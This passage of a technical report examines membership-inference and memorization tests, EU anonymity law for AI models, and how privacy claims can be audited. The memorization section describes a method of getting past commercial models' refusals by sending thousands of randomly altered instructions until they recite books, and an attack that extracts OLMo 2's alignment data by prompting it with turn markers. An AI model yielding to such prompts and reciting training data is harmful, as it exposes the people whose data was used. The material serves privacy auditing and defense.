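| Self-supervised, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| Distillation on synthetic images | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Differential privacy, more noise | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
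| Differential privacy, less noise | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Differential privacy, least noise | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

Distillation on synthetic images was one of the worst defenses without differential privacy, though it looked the safest of them under the usual test. The student trains only on images that a generator produces with the teacher's help, so it never processes a private image or its label. The teacher's answers on the synthetic images evidently still pass the wrong labels to the student, though Aerni and colleagues did not work out how.

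RelaxLoss aims to prevent overfitting by reversing the training step whenever a batch's average loss falls below a threshold. It failed to protect training data even against an ordinary attack. One likely reason is that the rule applies to the batch average, so the model can still memorize one odd record while the rest of the batch keeps the average up.

HAMP did best, but much of its advantage may come from the randomized confidences. When Aerni and colleagues removed the randomization and kept only the training changes, the likelihood-ratio attack on the canaries was more than twice as successful as their adapted attack on the full defense. They suspect that a stronger attack using only the model's top answer would close this gap.

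The canary results apply to very unusual records. Aerni and colleagues confirmed for undefended models that such records occur naturally in CIFAR-10, but they did not repeat this check for each defense, so a typical dataset might contain no record as exposed as the canaries. They also used only one dataset.

### A weak baseline

Proposals for new defenses usually argue that differential privacy reduces accuracy too much. But none of the five original evaluations compared its defense with a private CIFAR-10 model above 80% accuracy. Aerni and colleagues trained more accurate private models by using newer techniques and adding much less noise. The models' privacy budgets are in the thousands for the one with more noise and above 100 million for the one with less, too large for the formal guarantee to rule out any attack. But training still limits how far each record can move the parameters,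 which protects records in practice.

At about 88% accuracy, differentially private training exposed 2.7% of canaries, about a tenth as many as HAMP. At 91%, it exposed 9.5%, while the defenses with similar or slightly higher accuracy exposed at least 5.5 times as many. The advantage disappeared near 92%, where it exposed 63.2%, more than SELENA did at a higher accuracy. Both rates are too high for sensitive data. Feldman's argument that accurate models must memorize rare examples may explain why every method did badly at these accuracies.

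The comparison slightly favors differential privacy. Attacks on the self-supervised models could use internal representations, while attacks on the private models used only outputs. Aerni and colleagues also knew of no attack adapted to private training that needs only the finished model. The privacy budgets are too large to guarantee anything, so the low attack success rates on the private models are only lower bounds on leakage, as they would be for any other defense.

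### Do these attacks threaten well-trained models?

A test can also overstate leakage by attacking a model that nobody would deploy. Two papers from March 2026, by overlapping authors, argue that this is common. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer ran the likelihood-ratio attack with 256 shadow models on four datasets under three training recipes. The standard recipe copies the one Carlini and colleagues used. The second adds stronger augmentation, dropout or weight decay, and the third also starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. Each cell gives the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate for the best version of the attack, then the model's accuracy.

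| Dataset | Standard recipe | More regularization | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.3%, 93.6% | 3.5%, 94.1% | 0.8%, 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.8%, 69.3% | 3.1%, 68.2% | 2.4%, 83.6% |
| Purchase-100 | 4.5%, 94.9% | 0.8%, 93.2% | not tested |
| Traffic signs | 0.3%, 98.7% | not tested | 0.2%, 98.9% |

Regularization reduced accuracy only slightly, and pretraining improved it. The reductions in attack success are a little smaller than the paper's headline figures, which use the same version of the attack against every recipe. On CIFAR-10, the version that works best against the standard recipe became 3.8 times less successful with more regularization, but an attacker who switched to the version that uses one variance for all records would see only about a threefold drop.

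The four researchers also question how much an attacker could trust a positive result. Most tests assume that half of the candidates are members, but a training set is usually a small part of a larger population. If π is the share of candidates who are members, then

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose that an attack has a true-positive rate of 3.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as on the regularized CIFAR-10 model, and that 10,000 of 100,000 candidates are members. It flags 350 members and 90 others, for a precision of about 80%. If only 1,000 are members, it flags 35 members and 99 others, and precision falls to 26%.

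Outside attackers also have to set their threshold without knowing the target's training records. When the researchers set it from the shadow models and aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the standard attack on the regularized CIFAR-10 model actually averaged 0.033%. The version with a single variance was steadier. It identified only 0.64% of the training images, or about 160, but an attacker could be fairly sure about those, since precision was 97% when one candidate in ten was a member and 80% when one in a hundred was.

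The set of flagged images also changed from run to run. Over twelve repetitions with different random seeds, the attack flagged 4,833 CIFAR-10 images at least once and only 367 every time. Rankings were more stable, with two repetitions sharing on average 330 of their 500 most exposed images. This instability makes it hard to list the vulnerable records in advance, but the researchers note that it doesn't make any particular released model safe. A released model can still expose someone's data even if another training run would have exposed someone else's instead.

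Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, go further. They reviewed 13 attacks, covering 61 combinations of attack and dataset, and set conditions for a real threat:

| Condition | How many met it |
|---|---|
| Training and test accuracy differ by at most 10 points | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough data |
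| The model's accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of 50 |
| Precision is at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 |
| The attack needs at most one extra model and modest computation | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions at once. To be certain of a hidden attribute, an attacker also needs a training set that covers the whole population, since otherwise someone else might match the known details. But if the set covers everyone, membership is already known. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that these attacks are a weak threat, that defenses such as differential privacy often reduce accuracy without any benefit, and that regulators could relax some requirements.

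The review shows that much of the older evidence comes from poor models, but failing the first two conditions means only that nobody tested the attack on a better model. The condition on computation is also strict, because one graphics card can train hundreds of shadow models for a small image network in little more than a day. The argument about covering the whole population doesn't fit the hospital example, where being in the training set reveals the disease by itself. Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that membership can be sensitive in this way but still require certainty, even though an insurer or employer might act on an 80% chance.

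The larger weakness is that both papers rely on rates over whole datasets. A low rate may mean that everyone is safe or that a few people are exposed. Distillation on synthetic images had a rate of 1.3% on ordinary images and 72.2% on canaries, while the most protective private model rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%. The pretrained CIFAR-10 network's 0.8% could be either case. Khalil and colleagues found that images far from the center of their class stay exposed even in models that don't overfit, which gives some reason for caution.

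Jebreel, Sánchez, Khalil and Domingo-Ferrer suggest dividing the loss on unseen data by the loss on training data as a quick warning sign that requires no attack. Across 41 models, higher ratios were associated with more successful attacks, and ratios below 2 with low leakage. The standard CIFAR-10 recipe had a ratio of 71, although its accuracy gap was only about 6 points. But a defense that keeps the training loss from falling too low, as RelaxLoss does, would lower this ratio directly without necessarily protecting unusual records.

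### What a sound test contains

The critics and Aerni and colleagues mostly disagree about how to interpret attacks, and their advice on testing is compatible. A sound test of a regularized model would do the following:

1. Compare models of similar accuracy. These should include a well-tuned model without the regularizer and a differentially private model with little noise. An overfitted baseline makes any regularizer look protective.
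2. Plant canaries that suit the training method, and report results for them separately from results for ordinary records. Wrong labels are a good default, but methods that ignore labels need unusual inputs, and methods that label records with other models need near-copies.
3. Use everything the attacker could obtain. For label smoothing, this includes the probabilities of the wrong classes. For augmentation, it includes the model's answers on altered copies. For distillation, it means testing the teacher's records as well as the student's.
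4. Train the shadow models with the same regularizer, run several attacks and report the strongest. *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools* (2025) documents how much attacks differ from one another and proposes combining them. On the distilled mathematics model, a loss attack was close to guessing while another attack succeeded.
5. Report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, with enough non-members to measure it, and the precision for a realistic share of members. If the claim concerns outsiders, set the threshold without using the target's own training records.
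6. Repeat the training with different random seeds, because one model may expose records that another does not.

The earlier comparisons of ordinary regularizers lack at least one of these parts. Li and colleagues, for example, found that label smoothing weakened the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, but they averaged the attack's success over the whole dataset, so their result can't show whether smoothing made the most unusual images any safer.

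## What should be asked of a privacy claim about a frontier model?

Nobody can train 64 copies of a frontier language model to measure what it leaks about 500 planted records, so outsiders usually have to judge a developer's privacy claim on weaker evidence. In Europe, the strongest claim a developer can make is that its model is anonymous, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't apply to anonymous information.

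### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. In 2024 the Irish authority asked it whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The answer in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) was no, so authorities have to assess each model separately. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of both of these events is insignificant "for any data subject":

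- Someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model.
- Someone obtains such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

The phrase "for any data subject" means that good protection on average is not enough. A model that exposes one person in 50,000 fails the test, even if it protects everyone else.

A developer gains a lot by showing that running its model involves no personal data. The GDPR then doesn't apply to that use, and the model stays lawful to run even if the developer broke the law when it collected the training data.

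Regularization counts in a developer's favor. Paragraph 52 of the opinion lists methods that improve generalization and reduce overfitting among the training choices that may make people harder to identify, along with, "crucially", privacy techniques such as differential privacy. Under paragraph 48, no item on the list is conclusive. Label smoothing and sharpness-aware minimization both fit the description in paragraph 52, yet both increased leakage in experiments. An authority that gives credit for regularization should therefore ask which method the developer used, how strongly they applied it, and how leakage changed.

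The opinion also lists attacks that a developer should test against, including membership inference, model inversion, regurgitation of training data, and attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows some details about a person works out a missing one. Passing these tests is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Authorities should also consider attackers who have the model's parameters, since a filter on a chatbot's answers can't stop them. Authorities may accept lighter testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one that anyone can download.

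The documentation that authorities should look for includes the ratio of training data to parameters. This fits the theory of Tan and colleagues, in which extra parameters per record help the attacker. The ratio is a crude guide for a language model because it doesn't show how often a passage occurs in the training data.

### Do language models store personal data?

In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), published five months earlier, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) gave two arguments that language models store no personal data.

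A language model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the fragments "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its parameters capture how likely fragments are to follow one another. No fragment stands for a particular person, unlike a vehicle identification number, which European courts have treated as personal data.

Under European case law, a way of identifying someone counts only if it is lawful and doesn't take disproportionate time, cost or labor. The HmbBfDI also argues that extraction requires expertise and access to the training data to check the output, and that bypassing a developer's safeguards might be illegal in Germany.

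If Hamburg is right, people can't demand that a developer correct or erase their data in the model itself, only in its inputs and outputs. A company would also be allowed to use a model that somebody else trained unlawfully.

The argument about fragments is weak. An ordinary text file also stores a name as a series of numbers, none of which stands for a person, and what matters is whether someone can recover the name. The EDPB takes this position on model parameters. Hamburg is right that nobody can reconstruct the whole training set from a model, but this does not protect a person whose record can be recovered.

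The argument about effort is better, but it depends on facts that can change. It also overstates the need for training data, since the researchers who attacked GPT-2 checked its output with Google searches. The HmbBfDI sets aside membership inference and model inversion because they don't retrieve stored text, but the EDPB expects developers to test for both.

Other German institutions have since moved away from Hamburg's position. When the federal data protection commissioner (BfDI, 2025) opened a consultation on AI models, it stated that they can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting books from production language models* that a German court, in a copyright case against OpenAI, ruled that text memorized in a model's parameters can itself be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they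 wrote, and copyright law doesn't settle what counts as personal data, but the ruling is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model holds only fragments.

### Comparing the model with and without one person

In July 2026 the EDPB proposed a more precise test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, which would update the 2014 guidance that the opinion relied on. The EDPB took public comments on the draft until October 30.

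The draft guidelines set three criteria for anonymous data: nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something specific and meaningful about the person. Data that fail a criterion need further analysis before anyone can call them anonymous. The inference criterion matters most for AI models, and it covers both answers obtained by prompting a model and membership inference. In one example, an attacker works out that Alex's record was in a rowing club's dataset, and therefore that Alex belongs to the club.

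A model can infer something about a person without revealing that person's data. It might predict from Mia's age and weight that she has diabetes because it has learned about people like her. To test whether an inference depends on a person's records, the EDPB suggests producing the data or model twice, once from the full dataset and once without those records. If the inference about Mia works equally well both times, it comes from facts about the population, but if it works only when her records are included, it depends on them.

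Feldman's memorization score, the likelihood-ratio attack and differential privacy all rely on this comparison between training with and without a person's data, so the legal and technical questions are now nearly the same. Testing only the finished model doesn't answer either. Retraining a frontier model without each person's data is impossible, but a developer can plant canaries in the training data instead.

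Under the draft's criterion, an attack can also succeed even if it works on only one person in a large dataset. The draft sensibly limits this. For example, a method that correctly infers one employee's salary doesn't breach the criterion if the attacker can't tell which salary is right. The same reasoning favors measuring the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

Hamburg's argument about effort looks weaker under this draft. The EDPB expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of attacks, and it cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It also doesn't treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one, so terms of service that forbid extraction offer limited reassurance. Anonymous data become personal again if identification becomes likely enough. A claim of anonymity should therefore be dated, and the developer should retest periodically.

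### How developers measure memorization

Developers usually measure memorization by giving a model 50 tokens of training text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly, as Borkar and colleagues did. Ahmed and colleagues call this the most common procedure in research and in the reports that accompany frontier models, citing those for Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3. The test takes little compute, and developers can repeat it on every model. But it misses passages shorter than 100 tokens, copies with one changed word, and text that a different prompt would bring out.

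Ahmed and colleagues tried a more persistent attack on four commercial models in August and September 2025, using only the models' text output:

1. Give the model the opening words of a book and tell it to continue word for word.
2. If it refuses, send randomly altered versions of the instruction, up to 10,000 of them, until one produces a close enough continuation.
3. Keep asking the model to continue until it refuses, reaches the end or uses up the budget.
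4. Count the share of the book that appears in the output in long, nearly exact blocks.

The table shows the results of one run per model on the first Harry Potter novel.

| Model | Altered instructions needed | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. All four models are old, and newer ones may behave differently. The books were also a severe test, because Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose ones that an open Llama model had already memorized. Even so, most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less.

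Famous novels are not personal data, and a novel's text probably appears in a training set many more times than a patient's letter does, so the experiment is more useful as evidence about safeguards than about leaks of personal data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused the plain instruction and then recited almost the entire book, so its refusal was not evidence of how much it had memorized. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorized more than it produced.

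Exact matching can also miss leakage of the smaller datasets that developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions or solve problems. *Extracting alignment data in open models* describes an attack on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The attackers prompted the model with only the markers that open a user's turn in a conversation, which appear only in this later training data, and the model generated both a question and an answer. They collected a million such texts and searched the 939,000 training examples for the closest match to each.

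A letter-by-letter comparison found almost no outputs that seemed to be memorized, but a comparison using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, found at least ten times as many matches. One output repeated a multiple-choice math problem from the training data along with its correct answer, but changed the wrong options. It scored 0.99 out of 1 by meaning and only 0.70 by letters. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 counts a text as approximately memorized if it scores above 0.9 on a letter-based measure, so that test would have missed this output.

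A model called Open-Reasoner-Zero also repeated some of its reinforcement learning problems word for word, even though this kind of training rewards good answers and doesn't directly reward reproducing the questions.

Similarity in meaning is weaker evidence of memorization than an exact copy, since a model could write a common type of math problem without having trained on that particular problem. The main experiment did not compare the model with one trained without the examples. The attack also needs control over the conversation markers, which commercial services normally don't give users. The result is a good reason to ask developers about every stage of training, but it doesn't measure what closed models leak.

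### Why a near-chance result is weak evidence

Developers and researchers often report that membership inference against a large pretrained model does little better than guessing. A model trained on trillions of tokens changes very little in response to one ordinary document that it processes once, which may partly explain this result.

An average can also conceal the exposure of more people at this scale. If an attack identifies one training document in 10,000 with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, its AUC is 0.50005. In a training set of ten billion documents, that attack exposes a million. A test on a random sample of 1,000 training documents would have about a 10% chance of including any of them.

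The attack may also be weak. The strongest tests use shadow models, and few researchers can afford to train even one large language model for the purpose. In *Strong membership inference attacks on massive datasets and (moderately) large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the likelihood-ratio attack, which uses shadow models, on GPT-2-style models with up to a billion parameters, trained on web text. The attack clearly beat random guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in realistic settings. This suggests that large training sets protect most records, and that an AUC of 0.5 from an attack that uses less compute may partly reflect the attack's weakness.

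A near-chance result on pretraining data also reveals little about later training, the stage at which Lu and colleagues' attack on distilled models succeeded.

### What a formal guarantee protects

A differential privacy guarantee holds even against attacks that nobody has tested, but it covers a particular unit of data. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open language model with one billion parameters that it pretrained entirely with differential privacy. Its privacy budget is at most 2, with a failure probability of about one in ten billion, and the protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

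For one sequence, this is a strong guarantee. An attacker with a false-positive rate of 0.1% can identify at most about 0.74% of the training sequences. For a person whose details appear in several sequences, the budget is multiplied by the number of sequences:

| Sequences about the person | Effective budget | Highest possible true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
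| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | no limit |

The guarantee doesn't rule out the model having learned about someone who appears on hundreds of web pages. It also made the model much less useful, since Google judged it to be about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

A developer might instead apply differential privacy only when fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuning data but not anything the model memorized in pretraining.

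### Six questions

These questions apply to any statement that a model is private, anonymous or free of memorization:

1. Which attack did the developer run? The goldfish loss, for example, prevents much recitation while leaving membership inference possible.
2. Which records did the test cover? Ask for results on the most exposed records, and whether the developer counted sequences, documents or people.
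3. What was the comparison? For memorization, it should be a model that didn't train on the records. For a regularizer, it should be a model of similar accuracy without it.
4. What access did the attacker have? Answers filtered by a service, full probabilities and the parameters themselves can all give different results.
5. Whose data did the model train on, and at which stage? Include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any teacher model.
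6. How much leakage could the test have missed? A small sample may contain none of the exposed records.

### An invented claim

Suppose a company fine-tunes a frontier model on 200,000 customer-support conversations with 40,000 customers. It uses the fine-tuned model as a teacher to write new answers to the same customers' questions, then trains a smaller student model on those answers. It releases the student through a public online service and announces, "Our model is anonymous. We used dropout, weight decay and early stopping to prevent overfitting. The model reproduced none of 10,000 training passages, and a membership inference attack had an AUC of 0.51."

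The recitation test used the standard 50-token prompts and found no copies among 10,000 random passages. That result is useful, but if the true rate were 0.03%, the test would still find none about one time in 20. At that rate, if the conversations contain two million passages, 600 of them could be recoverable. The test also skipped messages shorter than 100 tokens, and a customer can easily give an address or account number in 20 tokens.

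The AUC of 0.51 does not rule out a serious privacy leak, because an attack that identifies 2% of the conversations with certainty and guesses about the rest would have the same AUC. Such an attack would identify 4,000 conversations and, if each involves a different customer, expose one customer in ten. The company should report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, counted by customer.

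The list of regularizers adds very little support to the privacy claim without a comparison. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, weight decay barely changed the best attack's success, and stopping at the best validation score often came too late to prevent memorization. The company could run the same tests on a version trained without the three methods, which is practical because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

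The developer could also invent 1,000 support conversations, give each a random eight-digit account number, and add half of them to the teacher's fine-tuning data. If the student completes one of the planted numbers when given the text before it, a lucky guess is very unlikely, since a single guess is right one time in 100 million. If the student reproduces none of them, the rate for records like these could still be as high as about 0.6%. The 500 conversations left out of training serve as the comparison group for membership inference.

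Next, the auditor should ask how the company sent its test prompts. If they went through the public service, a filter may have blocked private text that the model would otherwise have revealed. The tests should be repeated without the filter. If a contractor or business customer will hold a copy of the model, the tests should also be run with access to its parameters.

Distillation makes it harder to say whose data is at risk. The student model trained directly on the customers' questions, and it may have picked up details from the original replies through the teacher's answers, as Dankers and Raunak's student translation models did with the name of a website. The company needs to test for leaks of both the questions and the original replies. If its 10,000 passages came only from the teacher's rewritten answers, it never tested the original replies.

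Differential privacy would give the company a firmer basis for its claim, but only if it set a small budget for each customer and applied it when training both the teacher and the student, since both use the customers' data. A budget of 2 for each conversation becomes 10 for a customer with five conversations, the average here, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% a budget of 10 gives no useful limit on an attack's true-positive rate.

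The company's published evidence supports the claim that, on the day of the test, 50-token prompts sent through its service probably would have made the model recite fewer than 0.03% of the passages long enough to test. That evidence isn't enough to claim that the model is anonymous.
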